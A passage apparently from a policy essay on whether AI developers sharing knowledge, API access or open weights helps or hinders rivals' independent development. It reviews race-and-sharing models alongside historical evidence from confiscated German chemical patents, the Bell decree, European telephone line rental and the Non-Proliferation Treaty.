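Both sides accept the deal only at a gap of 2. At a gap of 1, the leader would share, but the laggard has too good a chance of overtaking it to stay out of the race. At 3 or more, the laggard would accept, but the leader is so likely to win anyway that it keeps its discoveries. Even at 2, the leader only narrowly prefers the deal, so slightly different numbers could rule it out.

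Lower stakes make a deal impossible in this example. If the penalty for losing is 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard accepts a deal at every gap because it has less to fear from defeat. But the leader also has less to fear, so it prefers to race. At a gap of 1, sharing is still worth 46.2 to the leader, while keeping its discovery and racing is now worth 47.4, and its preference for racing grows as the gap widens. *The IAEA Solution* therefore concludes that when being first matters a great deal, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

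That conclusion also depends on how much ordinary AI progress is worth. A laggard with no hope of winning will still do research if each discovery is worth making for its own sake, which in this example happens when *α* is above about 0.33. Below that, a distant laggard gives up even if the leader offers nothing. A leader that is far ahead may still share to prevent the laggard's failures, but in this example only if *α* is no higher than 0.5. When *α* is 0.9, a distant laggard does research and a leader far ahead doesn't share, so both have a reason to make a deal only if the race is fairly close. If ordinary progress is worth even more, they may not agree at any gap.

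AI today looks more like the high-value case. Cursor considered Composer 2 worth training even though it trailed OpenAI's model on Cursor's own benchmark. If that is typical, a large lead alone won't make others drop out, and the leader will have little reason to compensate them for doing so.

Under the deal, the laggard stops spending on research, so by that measure sharing has ended its independent development. (Stafford and Trager note that a real agreement might permit research in related areas.) But the laggard still gains knowledge each year and could resume the race from the same distance behind. The leader keeps sharing because the laggard remains able to build its own system. By maintaining that ability, the shared knowledge helps sustain the agreement that replaces the laggard's own research.

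### Why payments can fail

The leader could also share nothing and instead pay the laggard to stay out of the race. Stafford and Trager found that such a deal works in some cases but fails in others because the leader's knowledge keeps growing while the laggard's does not.

Suppose the laggard would give up without being paid once it was ten discoveries behind. The leader would then have no reason to keep paying. The laggard would foresee this and resume its research at nine, while it still had some chance. The leader would foresee that too and stop paying at eight. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step back to the first payment, so the two never make the deal. A single large payment at the start is no better, since the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

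Sharing knowledge avoids the problem by keeping the gap between the leader and the laggard constant. The leader has as much reason to share after the twentieth discovery as after the first, because the laggard is just as close behind. Sharing succeeds where payments fail mainly when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is a long way off. Frequent discoveries let the laggard predict when payments will end, but they don't undermine sharing, since the gap stays the same. In some other cases, only payments work.

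API access to a model is more like a payment than like shared knowledge. Stafford and Trager mention such access in a footnote as another way for the leader to compensate the laggard, but do not model it. Their payoffs can still indicate what would happen if access taught the laggard nothing.

In the example with a gap of 2, the leader could let the laggard use its older discoveries without explaining how they work. After two new discoveries, the laggard can use two more than at the start, but it is now four behind in what it knows. Honouring the deal for ever would then be worth 55.2 to the leader, while cutting off access and racing would be worth 64.7, partly because the leader would regain sole use of the two shared discoveries and partly because the laggard would restart from further back. In the deal with shared knowledge, the leader does slightly better by honouring it after every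 discovery.

The leader might not cut off access immediately, since it benefits from every period in which the laggard does no research. But the temptation to cut off access grows with each discovery, and the laggard has reason to restart its own programme before that happens. A promise to stop building in return for access is therefore fragile if the laggard learns nothing from using the model.

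This inference concerns recipients that give up their programmes as part of a bargain, whereas most customers of an AI company simply buy a service. It still suggests that a recipient worried about losing access should want to learn something from the arrangement, even if it has no plans to build its own AI. Distillation is one way to do that. A supplier that prevents distillation protects its lead but makes its promise of continued access less credible.

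### Cheating in secret

So far each state can see what the other does. Stafford and Trager also consider two separate versions of the model in which it can't.

In one of them, the laggard can do research in secret while it continues to receive the leader's discoveries. The leader would notice if the laggard made extensive use of anything beyond what had been shared, and a failure would also reveal the secret research. But the laggard might reach transformative AI first, and it falls no further behind if its research goes badly. For some parameter values, this is so tempting that the leader expects the laggard to cheat, and a deal can't work. For others, the laggard does better by keeping its promise, even though nobody can check. That tends to happen if transformative AI is far off, or if failures are very likely or very harmful, because the chance of winning then isn't worth the expense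 of research and the risk of an accident.

In the other version, the leader can hide its discoveries, so the laggard can't demand an old discovery for each new one the leader makes. Instead, the leader promises to share one discovery every *K* periods. The gap between them now varies with luck. If the leader goes long enough without a discovery, the laggard catches up and the leader has nothing left to share. The laggard can't tell this apart from cheating, so the deal collapses. Stafford and Trager still found parameter values for which both sides would enter such an agreement. With these values, discoveries come at a moderate pace, have moderate value, and each have a low chance of being transformative.

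They suspect that hidden research matters less in practice than it might seem. A laggard would have trouble concealing a very large programme, because it would have to hire people and acquire resources. A little undetected cheating may even help, by making the deal attractive to a laggard that would otherwise refuse. The leader can probably hide a discovery only by not selling products based on it. But these are plausibility arguments, and neither version of the model covers a race in which both sides can cheat undetected.

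### Labs that publish everything

In Stafford and Trager's deal, the leader and the laggard keep a fixed gap between them. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks what would happen if AI developers shared so completely that no gap remained.

Gan's model covers a takeoff period, which starts with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of *N* labs chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A lab that does more capability research reaches that final AI sooner but has less time to learn how to make its models safe. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's potential gains. Otherwise, each lab has a business of a certain value, and one lab also wins a prize for commercial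 leadership. Labs that finish early are more likely to win it.

Gan measures the benefit of going slower as a reduction in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly danger of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of *H* means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*). *V* is how much the industry's cumulative hazard would fall if all the labs took one more month.

Now suppose the labs are level and one of them considers taking an extra month on its own.

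- Its research accounts for only 1/*N* of the industry's hazard, so the delay reduces the hazard by *V*/*N*.
- Having to wait longer for its earnings costs the lab *r*, its monthly discount rate.
- The delay also hurts its odds of winning the prize. In Gan's model *κ* measures how strongly a head start affects those odds, and is unrelated to the cost of losing in Stafford and Trager's. A month's delay reduces the lab's chance of winning from 1/*N* by about *κ*(1/*N*)(1 − 1/*N*). If the prize makes up a share *π* of everything the labs stand to gain, this costs the lab *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N* as a proportion of its expected earnings.

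The lab accepts the delay only if *V*/*N* is at least *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*. Multiplying by *N* gives

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

If a common rule made all the labs take the extra month, nobody's odds would change and the industry would benefit from the whole reduction in hazard. The delay would then be worthwhile whenever

*V* ≥ *r*.

With Gan's values of *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25% a month, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, a racing lab accepts a month's delay only if the delay cuts the hazard by at least about 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule, a cut of 0.25 percentage points would be enough.

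Publication can have the same effect as the rule. If every lab publishes its findings immediately, they all work from the same frontier and reach the technology together, so each has the same chance of winning the prize whatever it does. When findings are shared this way, a lab that cuts back its research slows the whole industry, but by only 1/*N* as much as if every lab cut back. It therefore weighs a hazard reduction of *V*/*N* against a loss from waiting of *r*/*N*, and the condition is again *V* ≥ *r*.

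Gan's results for three labs are as follows.

| | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs keep separate frontiers, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, or immediate publication by every lab | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Research continues even at a share of 0.06%. Gan assumes that each lab's computing power doubles every six months, so by the end of the 69 months, 0.06% of it is more than the lab's entire computing power at the start.

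These are numbers for a scenario, not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan assumed that racing labs use 50% of their computing power for research and set *κ* to produce that share, so the race in the first row is an input to the model. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the common rule allows a research share of 0.72% and reduces the chance to about 4%. The result has the same direction, but the gain is much smaller.

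The result also depends on safety knowledge improving over time. If that knowledge didn't improve, a delay would only expose the labs to danger for longer, *V* would be negative, and neither a common rule nor publication would slow the labs down.

In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, when spillovers are large, firms that decide separately do less research than they would choose together. In Gan's model, labs that share everything do exactly as much research as they would choose together. One reason is that research has no cost of its own there, so labs don't save money by leaving it to the others. If research did have such a cost, they might do even less of it.

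Gan's result determines only the average research share. Three labs at 0.06% each would give the same outcome as one lab at 0.18% and two that do no research and rely on what it publishes. Complete sharing could therefore leave every lab with its own programme or reduce the number of programmes to one, and the model does not predict which.

Gan says real releases fall short of the ideal in three ways. They are delayed, they leave out research that labs keep private, and they reach foreign rivals, whom the model doesn't include. The delay gives the publishing lab a temporary head start, so labs still race to some extent. At Gan's value of *κ*, keeping a finding private for three months improves a lab's odds against each rival by about 25%. Private research also gives labs a reason to speed up again, and even a developer that publishes its weights may keep its training methods private.

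The result also requires every lab to take part. Gan doesn't work out what happens if only one lab publishes, but does consider what happens if only one slows down. If that lab cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. A lab that published alone would probably fare worse than one that slowed down alone, because it would give its rivals useful findings and get none in return.

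### Learning how far ahead a rival is

A company that sells access to a model also shows its rivals roughly how good the model is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines whether knowing a rival's capability makes a race more or less dangerous. In its model, each of two states has a given capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A state's performance in the race is its capability minus its safety level. The winner deploys the technology, and its safety level is the probability that this doesn't end in disaster. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0 to both sides, and a safe victory by the rival is worth 1 − *η*, where *η* measures the enmity between them.

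The simplest case is a race that the better performer always wins. Suppose that both states know their capabilities, and that the leader is ahead by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, losing to it is worth (1 − *η*)*s* to the laggard. Winning is worth the laggard's own level of safety, so the laggard will cut that level as far as (1 − *η*)*s* in order to win, but no further. The leader stays in front if its lead makes up the difference, which is *ηs*. The safest level it can afford is therefore

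*s* = *Δ*/*η*,

up to a maximum of 1. With *η* = 0.9, a leader that is ahead by 0.9 can be completely safe. If it is ahead by 0.45, it accepts a 50% chance of disaster, and if it is ahead by 0.09, a 90% chance.

Learning the size of the capability gap can thus lead states to take fewer risks or more. States that discover they are far apart have little to gain from cutting corners, whereas states that discover they are close may take enormous risks. If each state knows only its own capability, states in a close race take fewer risks because neither knows that the race is close. But a weak state also never learns that it has no chance, so it keeps taking risks to win.

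Which effect is stronger depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that, overall, public knowledge of capabilities makes the race less dangerous unless it is highly decisive. An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), plots the risk for one set of values, with *η* at 0.9. In that plot, public knowledge is the more dangerous condition only when the measure of decisiveness is above about 6. At that level, a state with a performance lead of 0.1 has about a 65% chance of winning, and one with a lead of 0.5 has about a 95% chance.

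It isn't obvious which side of that line AI falls on. Emery and colleagues suggest that if developers can reach transformative AI by scaling up known methods with more computing power, the race could be highly decisive and concealing progress would be safer. If the way is still unclear, luck matters more and openness is better.

Forms of sharing differ in what they reveal and in how they affect the gap. Access shows the recipient how capable a model is but doesn't necessarily bring the recipient closer to building one. It may still mislead, because a developer can withhold its best model. Transfer both reveals the leader's capability and narrows the gap. In the decisive race above, narrowing the gap from 0.45 to 0.09 would raise the chance of disaster from 50% to 90%. *Safety Not Guaranteed* presents a related model in which, if competitors are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not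 very capable, the laggard uses a risky technology only once it has caught up with the leader. In these cases, helping the laggard catch up could lead it to take the risk.

This seems to contradict Gan's model, in which labs are safest when they share everything and stay level. Gan's labs can't use their research to pull ahead, because everyone else gets it immediately. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states can still win by cutting corners, and they have the strongest reason to try when they are level. A developer that shares what it knew last year but keeps this year's work secret could bring rivals close together without removing the incentive to cut corners.

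The losers of the race may also cause harm, since a system can be dangerous without being the most advanced. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's choices matter more for safety relative to the winner's. This is partly because each state then bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness. Sharing capabilities could increase this danger if it gives more parties a system powerful enough to cause a disaster.

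### Who decides and what they can observe

The models differ on whether rivals can keep a promise to hold back. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge would fail because each lab would gain by speeding up again. Stafford and Trager find that a pledge can hold without any outside authority. The results differ largely because the states in Stafford and Trager's model respond to each other's behaviour from one period to the next, whereas Gan's labs each choose a research share once and keep to it, so they can't punish a rival for breaking its word. The states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model also choose only once. Actual developers do react to each other, which favours Stafford and Trager's conclusion, provided that developers notice a breach in time.

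All three models treat each competitor as a single decision-maker. Stafford and Trager allow for research by private companies, as long as a state has better access to it than its rival, for instance through export controls or informal pressure. But a company that sells access or publishes weights has its own reasons for doing so and probably doesn't consider how losing the race would harm its country. It also can't promise that its government will let the sharing continue. A government that receives the technology may find it just as hard to promise that none of its companies will do research.

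Stafford and Trager's deal also assumes that the laggard can learn only from the leader. A laggard that breaks the agreement loses the leader's help, but this is a much weaker punishment if it can download another developer's model, as Cursor did with Kimi. Other sources may also help agreements on access. If open-weight models keep the laggard from falling far behind, it can still threaten to race even though it learns nothing from the leader's API.

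The models also make assumptions about what competitors can see. In Stafford and Trager's main model, both sides know exactly how many discoveries each has made. They acknowledge that there is no agreed way to count discoveries, and suggest that the leader could instead hand over all its research up to a certain date. Gan's result requires the labs to know that nobody is holding anything back. Monitoring how much computing power goes to safety can't assure them of this, because it doesn't make any findings public.

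In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states either know a rival's capability or don't. In reality, developers choose what to reveal. A developer with a large lead may want its rivals to know about it so that they give up, while one with a narrow lead may prefer to stay quiet. Rivals could then draw conclusions from silence as well as from publications, which the model doesn't cover. In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn readers not to rely too heavily on any single model, including their own.

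Distillation can also make a secret programme harder to detect. Stafford and Trager expect a large secret programme to show up in hiring and spending. A laggard that trains on the outputs of the leader's model may need much less of both, so it could make progress while appearing to be an ordinary customer. The leader would have to look for distillation in the requests it receives, and it may be hard to tell from heavy legitimate use.

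## Statistical studies of patents, telephone networks and export controls

The models of licensing and technology races show how sharing could change a company's own research, but not how much it has. Economists have measured the effects for some older technologies, mostly in cases where a government forced the owner to share. In these cases it is easier to estimate what recipients would have done without the shared technology, because the owner couldn't choose them and the timing had little to do with their plans.

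The patent studies compare how patenting changed over time in different fields. Suppose American inventors obtain ten patents a year in each of two fields, and the government then lets them use foreign patents in one of the fields. Some years later they obtain 15 a year in that field and 13 in the other. If the first field would also have grown by three anyway, the foreign patents added two a year. This estimate is wrong if something else changed in only one of the fields. It also can't show whether inventors did more research overall or just moved from one field to the other.

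### German patents licensed to American firms

German firms dominated synthetic organic chemistry before the First World War, receiving 70% of the US patents granted for synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910. The US government confiscated enemy-owned patents under the Trading with the Enemy Act. From 1919, the Chemical Foundation licensed them on the government's behalf to any interested American firm at below-market rates.

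*Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) examines 128,953 US chemical patents from 1875 to 1939, which the Patent Office sorts into 7,248 narrow subclasses. American firms took licences in 336 of these subclasses. After 1918, American inventors obtained 0.151 more patents a year in a subclass with a licence than in one without, which is about a quarter of the average subclass's 0.619 patents a year.

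The size of the effect depends on which subclasses are included and how patents are assigned to them. It drops to 16% if the sample excludes subclasses that the Patent Office created after the war. The Patent Office files many patents under several subclasses, and when Moser and Voena counted each patent only under its primary subclass, the increase was 8% and no longer statistically significant. The effect of each additional licence remained significant.

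American firms chose which patents to license, so the subclasses with licences may have differed from the rest in other ways. Before the war, domestic inventors accounted for only half of the patents in the licensed subclasses, compared with 85% across all the subclasses where confiscated patents were on offer. Firms were taking licences in fields where America was weak, and if such fields take longer to catch up, the simpler estimate of 0.072 extra patents a year per licence is too low. Moser and Voena therefore made another estimate based on the number of patents on offer in each subclass, which American firms didn't choose. This gave 0.306 extra patents a year per licence, assuming that a patent on offer had no effect unless a firm licensed it.

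The war had also temporarily removed German competitors, which could have encouraged invention even without the licences. But French inventors, who could not obtain the licences, did not patent more in the same subclasses. American inventors also increased their patenting by more than other non-German inventors did, although the difference was only 0.087 patents a year.

The effect took years to appear. It became statistically significant for patents granted in 1927 and was strongest after 1931. Since the Patent Office usually took two or three years to grant a patent, the largest increase in applications began six to nine years after most of the licences.

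Part of the reason is that the patents left out much of what a firm needed to know. BASF's patents on the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia, gave the temperatures and pressures but no details of the catalysts. The Winthrop Chemical Company acquired Bayer's production machinery as well as its patents, but couldn't work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell, because the authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors. Du Pont's first batches of indigo came out green. Money was also short, and Du Pont cut its dye research team by more than half in the recession of 1920.

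Firms seem to have learned mostly by using licences themselves. Each licence that Du Pont held was associated with 0.051 more Du Pont patents a year in that subclass, compared with 0.014 more for each licence held by another firm. Du Pont may have chosen licences that suited research it was already planning, so Moser and Voena treat this comparison as descriptive, not as proof of causation.

These results support Choi's argument that a licence can teach the licensee how to make the next advance. They are harder to reconcile with Gallini and Winter's model, in which licensing discourages research when one firm is far behind the other. However, patent counts don't show whether an American invention replaced a German process or was an improvement that was useless without it. The licences clearly helped American firms to invent, but it is less certain how far they helped those firms to do without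 German technology.

### The firms that lost their patents

The same episode provides evidence about the party that shares, though the German firms had no choice. In *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2015) studied 79,591 chemical patents in Germany from 1900 to 1930. They compared 101 research fields in which American firms had licensed German-owned patents with 111 fields without such licensing.

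After 1918, German inventors applied for 2.97 more patents a year in the fields with licences than in the others, an increase of 28% over the earlier average. Some of these were probably low-value patents that firms filed for strategic reasons. As a measure of quality, Baten and colleagues used patents that their owners kept up for at least five years, despite an annual fee that rose steeply. These increased by 17%.

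The 50 firms whose own patents had gone to American licensees increased their patent applications in these fields by 91% compared with other German firms. But these firms were unusual. Thirty were publicly traded, compared with 145 of the 4,764 others, and Bayer and BASF together had owned about two-thirds of the licensed patents. Patenting in the fields with licences may also have started to grow slightly faster before 1918.

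Baten and colleagues attribute the increase to competition, because it was largest in fields where there had been little competition before. A firm that loses control of an old product has more reason to invent a new one, which is the replacement effect in reverse. The German firms also kept their patents at home and could still patent new inventions in the United States. They obtained 259 US patents in 1911, 32 in 1919 and 353 in 1930. They had lost the rights to past work in one foreign market, which is a much smaller loss than having to share all their future inventions.

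### The Bell decree

In 1956 the Bell System, which ran most of the American telephone network, settled an antitrust lawsuit by agreeing to license all its existing patents without royalties. Many of these patents had uses outside telephones. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) matched Bell's patents with similar ones from other owners and compared how much later invention built on each group.

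They measured this by counting citations of Bell's patents in other companies' patents. Citations rose by 17%, or about 1,000, in the first five years, according to VoxEU's *How antitrust enforcement can spur innovation*, a summary of the research. It gives a back-of-the-envelope estimate that the extra patents were worth up to $5.7 billion in today's money. The working-paper version of *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* reports that most of the effect came from young and small companies.

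The lasting increase occurred only outside telecommunications, in industries where Bell owned patents but did not compete. In telecommunications, Bell both made equipment and ran the network that bought it, so a rival manufacturer could use Bell's inventions for free and still have few customers. The working paper concludes that licensing alone does not open a market that a dominant firm has closed to its rivals.

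This matters for AI because a company may have the technology to build a model but no way to sell it. Open weights wouldn't help a startup much if the leading developer also controlled the software through which customers use AI. They would help a company more if it had its own customers in a field where the leading developer isn't active. Thomson Reuters, which trains an open-weight model on its own data, is closer to that position.

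A citation shows that an inventor built on Bell's work, or at least had to acknowledge it, so the study measures the enabling effect well. It does not show whether companies that could now use Bell's patents for free gave up research on alternatives, because that research would have produced few citations of Bell anyway.

### Renting telephone lines

When European governments opened their telephone markets in the late 1990s, the former monopolies, or incumbents, owned the copper lines to people's homes, which were expensive to duplicate. European rules required incumbents to rent these lines to new entrants at regulated prices. This gave entrants access to the network, so they could serve customers without owning it.

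Many regulators hoped that entrants would start by renting and later build. This idea is called the ladder of investment. Bacache-Beauvallet, Bourreau and Gaudin (2014), in *Dynamic Entry and Investment in New Infrastructures*, give it three rungs:

1. Bitstream access, in which the incumbent upgrades the line for broadband and the entrant sells the service.
2. Local loop unbundling, in which the entrant rents the line itself and installs its own equipment.
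3. New access lines that the entrant builds.

An API is roughly like bitstream access, open weights like an unbundled line, and a model trained from scratch like a new network. Canva climbs this sort of ladder when it tries a feature with a third-party model, then trains its own model once the feature is popular.

Supporters of the ladder of investment argue that an entrant needs time to find customers and learn about costs before it can risk building a network. But an entrant that earns good profits from rented lines has less to gain from replacing them. Bourreau, Dogan and Manant explain in *A Critical Review of the "Ladder of Investment" Approach* that the regulator is therefore supposed to push the entrant to build, either by raising the rent over time or by announcing a date when the right to rent will end. The end date is like a withdrawal risk that the entrant can plan for, and it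 works only if the entrant believes the regulator will keep to it.

In theory, renting access to a network first can either delay or speed up an entrant's building of its own. *Progressive entry and the incentives to invest in alternative infrastructures* (Bourreau and Drouard, 2014) models an entrant that gains experience of the market while it rents. This experience delays building if the prospects for it were already good, and speeds it up if they were not. A low rent can also speed up building if it brings in customers from whom the entrant learns, provided that a network of its own is a realistic long-term possibility.

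Grajek and Röller (2012), in *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries*, tested how access rules affected investment by more than 70 telephone companies in 20 EU countries from 1997 to 2006. They scored each country's rules from 0 to 1 by how many of five access measures it had adopted. They measured investment as the yearly change in the value of a company's land, buildings and equipment.

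A simple comparison found no significant effect. But regulators may react to investment as well as influence it, so Grajek and Röller looked for changes in the rules that had other causes, such as rules in similar countries and the government's political views. With this correction, stricter access rules reduced investment by incumbents. Total investment by entrants rose because more companies entered the market, although the average entrant invested less in its own equipment. The two results for entrants are significant only at the 10% level, which is weak evidence.

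Grajek and Röller calculate that a 0.5 increase in the score, about what the older EU members experienced between 1997 and 2002, eventually cost the EU €16.4 billion in infrastructure. The figure is too high even if their estimates are right. Their equations use logarithms, and they read a change of 0.47 in a logarithm as 47%, an approximation that is accurate only for small changes. The table shows how an exact conversion changes the result, using their averages per country.

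| Long-run change in infrastructure | As published | Exact conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents | −47% (−€1.1 billion) | −37% (−€0.9 billion) |
| All entrants together | +96% (+€0.4 billion) | +161% (+€0.7 billion) |
| Net change per country | −€0.7 billion | −€0.1 billion |

With the exact figures, the loss for the whole EU would be roughly €3 billion. The direction of each effect stays the same, but entrants now make up for most of what incumbents no longer build.

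Deutsche Telekom, Germany's incumbent telephone operator, initiated and paid for the study, according to slides that Grajek and Röller (2011) presented in Vienna. The company had an interest in showing that access rules discourage investment. The result could still be right, but that interest is a reason to want independent confirmation, particularly as the result appears only after the correction.

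Grajek and Röller cite earlier studies with mixed results. Crandall, Ingraham and Singer found that low rents for lines in the United States led entrants to build fewer of their own. Hausman and Sidak reviewed five countries and concluded that the right to rent lines had not led incumbents or entrants to build more. But Chang, Koski and Majumdar found that low rents encouraged incumbents to invest. The European Commission reported in 2007 that around 80% of the EU's lines to homes still had no rival network. Few entrants had built their own lines to homes by then, although some might not have entered the market at all if they had been unable to rent.

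An entrant's investment is also an imperfect measure of its independence. A company that rents an unbundled line has to buy equipment to provide broadband over it. That equipment counts as infrastructure, even though the service still depends on the incumbent. Grajek and Röller had no data that separated such equipment from new networks. Cursor's spending on Composer 2 is ambiguous in the same way.

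### When supply stops

The First World War also suddenly cut the United States off from a foreign technology. In 1914 the country imported 90% of its indigo from Germany. Britain's naval blockade then stopped German dye shipments, the last of which arrived in March 1915. The price of indigo rose from 20 cents a pound in 1914 to nearly 70 cents in 1917, partly because the US Navy needed more blue uniforms.

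American firms had strong reasons to make their own dyes, and Congress added a tariff in 1916 to protect them. Yet in late 1919 they could produce only about a hundred more dyes than before the war. Their progress depended on knowledge as well as demand. Moser and Voena examined indigo patents separately, assuming that every indigo technology faced the same shortage. Each German licence added 0.027 patents a year to a subclass that averaged 0.04, an increase of 68%. The proportional effect was larger than for chemicals as a whole, which suggests that the shortage and the licensed knowledge reinforced each other.

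US export controls on technology for Chinese companies are a closer parallel to refusing access to AI, but they could either increase or reduce those companies' own research. A company that loses its American supplier gains more from a domestic replacement. It may also lose the components, tools and sales revenue that its research depends on.

The effect of a restriction also depends on the type of technology. Refusing access to a finished AI model takes away a substitute for building one, whereas refusing to sell advanced chips makes building one more expensive. A drop in a company's research after controls on components would therefore be weak evidence of how it would respond to losing access to a model.

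A study that compares companies under export controls with companies without them has difficulties that the chemical studies did not. The US government is likely to target technologically strong companies, whose research might have grown faster anyway. The Chinese government may respond with subsidies. Companies not yet under controls may prepare for them, so they no longer show what would have happened without the policy.

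The same data could support opposite conclusions about whether denying companies a technology increases their own research. Suppose that companies under export controls increase their research spending by 30% and similar companies increase theirs by 20%. Comparing the two groups suggests that the controls added 10 percentage points. If half of the other companies' increase came from fear of being controlled next, the controls added 20 points. If subsidies instead account for 15 of the controlled companies' 30 points, losing the supplier left those companies 5 points behind the others.

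Even a correct estimate of research spending would not show what the money bought. A company may spend more because it has to reproduce parts it used to import. It has then become more independent as measured by spending, although its products may be worse than before. The dye makers went through such a period, and American patents surged only after German firms had returned to the market.

### Transfer and access compared

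Taken at face value, these results partly match the distinction between transferring knowledge and giving access to a service. American chemical firms and users of Bell's patents received knowledge and invented more, while European telephone companies received a service and, on average, each built less of its own network. But the Bell decree also transferred knowledge within telecommunications, and invention there did not increase lastingly. And access to telephone lines increased entrants' total investment, because it allowed more companies to enter.

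The distinction also does not explain what happened to the owners. German chemical firms patented more after they lost control of their US patents, while European incumbents invested less once they had to rent out their lines. The scope of the obligation may explain this difference better. American firms could license only German patents that the government had already confiscated, and the Bell decree covered only existing patents. European incumbents also had to share the broadband networks they built later. Grajek and Röller found that regulators opened access further when incumbents invested more, which penalizes investment. If this carries over to AI, a developer that has to share only an old model would have less reason to cut its research than one that has to share every future model.

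Model weights also differ from patents in that they work immediately but reveal little about how they were made. A patent gives a firm some of the instructions for making an invention and the right to use it, but the firm still has to make the product work. A company can use downloaded weights for years without learning how to train a model, whereas Du Pont couldn't sell any indigo until it had learned how to make it. Open weights may therefore have a stronger substitution effect than the chemical licences did. They also have an enabling effect that patents lack, because a company can start training from them.

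The results may differ partly because the chemical and Bell studies counted patents, while the telephone study measured the value of buildings and equipment. No one knows whether entrants that rented lines invented more, or whether American chemical firms would have built more factories without the licences.

### Differences from AI

Most of the benefit of the chemical licences came six to nine years after licensing. An AI model may be out of date long before then. Even in chemistry, newer knowledge was more useful. Moser and Voena found that American inventors obtained 0.060 more patents a year in subclasses where the licensed patents were ten years younger. But a company that downloads a model doesn't need years to make it work. Harvey released its own model in the same year that it was still renting all of its AI. Because both the learning and the loss of value are faster in AI, the old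 studies give little guidance on which effect will be larger.

Entry into AI is also more expensive than it was in the industries where sharing had its clearest effect. Young and small companies could build on Bell's patents, but few such companies today could afford the computing power to train a frontier model, even if they knew the methods. Sharing knowledge with them would probably lead to more specialised models but few new rivals at the frontier. Telephone networks are more comparable in cost, but a copper line lasts for decades, whereas an AI developer has to keep paying for new models. A company that trains one model from scratch may have to go back to relying on other companies' models if it can't afford to train the next one.

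The sharing in these studies was compulsory, while AI developers mostly choose their customers and set the terms. American firms could license German patents even if they were likely to become competitors. An AI developer can turn away such a company, charge it more or forbid it to train on the model's outputs, so voluntary sharing may do less for independent development than the chemical licences did. But voluntary sharing could also do more. The German firms had left crucial details out of their patents and had no reason to help their new licensees. A developer with a stake in its partner's success might send engineers to explain what patents and licences leave out. Winthrop, which had Bayer's machines but nobody to run them, would have learned much faster with that kind of help.

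## Nuclear cooperation and weapons programmes

The German chemical firms and the Bell System shared their technology because a government made them. Nuclear suppliers have mostly shared theirs by choice, sometimes to strengthen an ally and sometimes to keep the recipient from building a weapon. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best-known attempt to prevent weapons programmes this way. Stafford and Trager use it as the real-world example for their model, in which a leader shares knowledge to keep a laggard out of the race.

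Civilian nuclear help matters for weapons because reactors and bombs need related materials. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to a few per cent uranium-235, the isotope that splits most easily. Bombs usually use uranium enriched to about 90%, but the same kind of plant can produce both. Reactors also create plutonium, which can be used in a bomb once a reprocessing plant has separated it from the used fuel. A country with an enrichment or reprocessing plant is therefore much closer to a weapon than one with only a reactor.

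### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get a right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will work towards disarmament. By April 2000 the treaty had 187 parties, according to the U.S. Department of State's *NPT Article IV* (2000).

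The original plan for the treaty didn't include an offer of technology. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed only that it should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states that lacked it. As Stafford and Trager recount, many of those states objected to a permanent division between countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them. The objectors included several countries that American intelligence had judged in 1958 could build a bomb within a decade. The superpowers particularly wanted these countries to join, because a treaty among countries with no prospect of building a bomb would have done very little to prevent proliferation.

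The superpowers began revising the draft in the second half of 1967, and their changes gave the other states much of what they wanted. Article III requires those states to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which also helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully. But the inspections must not hamper a country's economic or technological development. Article IV commits all members to "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses.

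Swango (2014), whose argument Stafford and Trager report, disputes that this was a trade. He argues that the United States was not committed in 1968 to helping states that renounced nuclear weapons, and that it was willing to share nuclear technology with some states that stayed outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the superpowers needed to promise technology to win over countries that were giving up the option of a bomb. Swango himself notes that non-aligned states and the superpowers' own allies said they could not join such an unequal system without getting something in exchange.

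Both sides may be right, because Swango's objection is about American intentions and the reply is about what other governments demanded. But a trade can restrain a recipient only if the supplier is willing to withhold the technology. If a country could get American reactors without joining the treaty, it had less reason to join.

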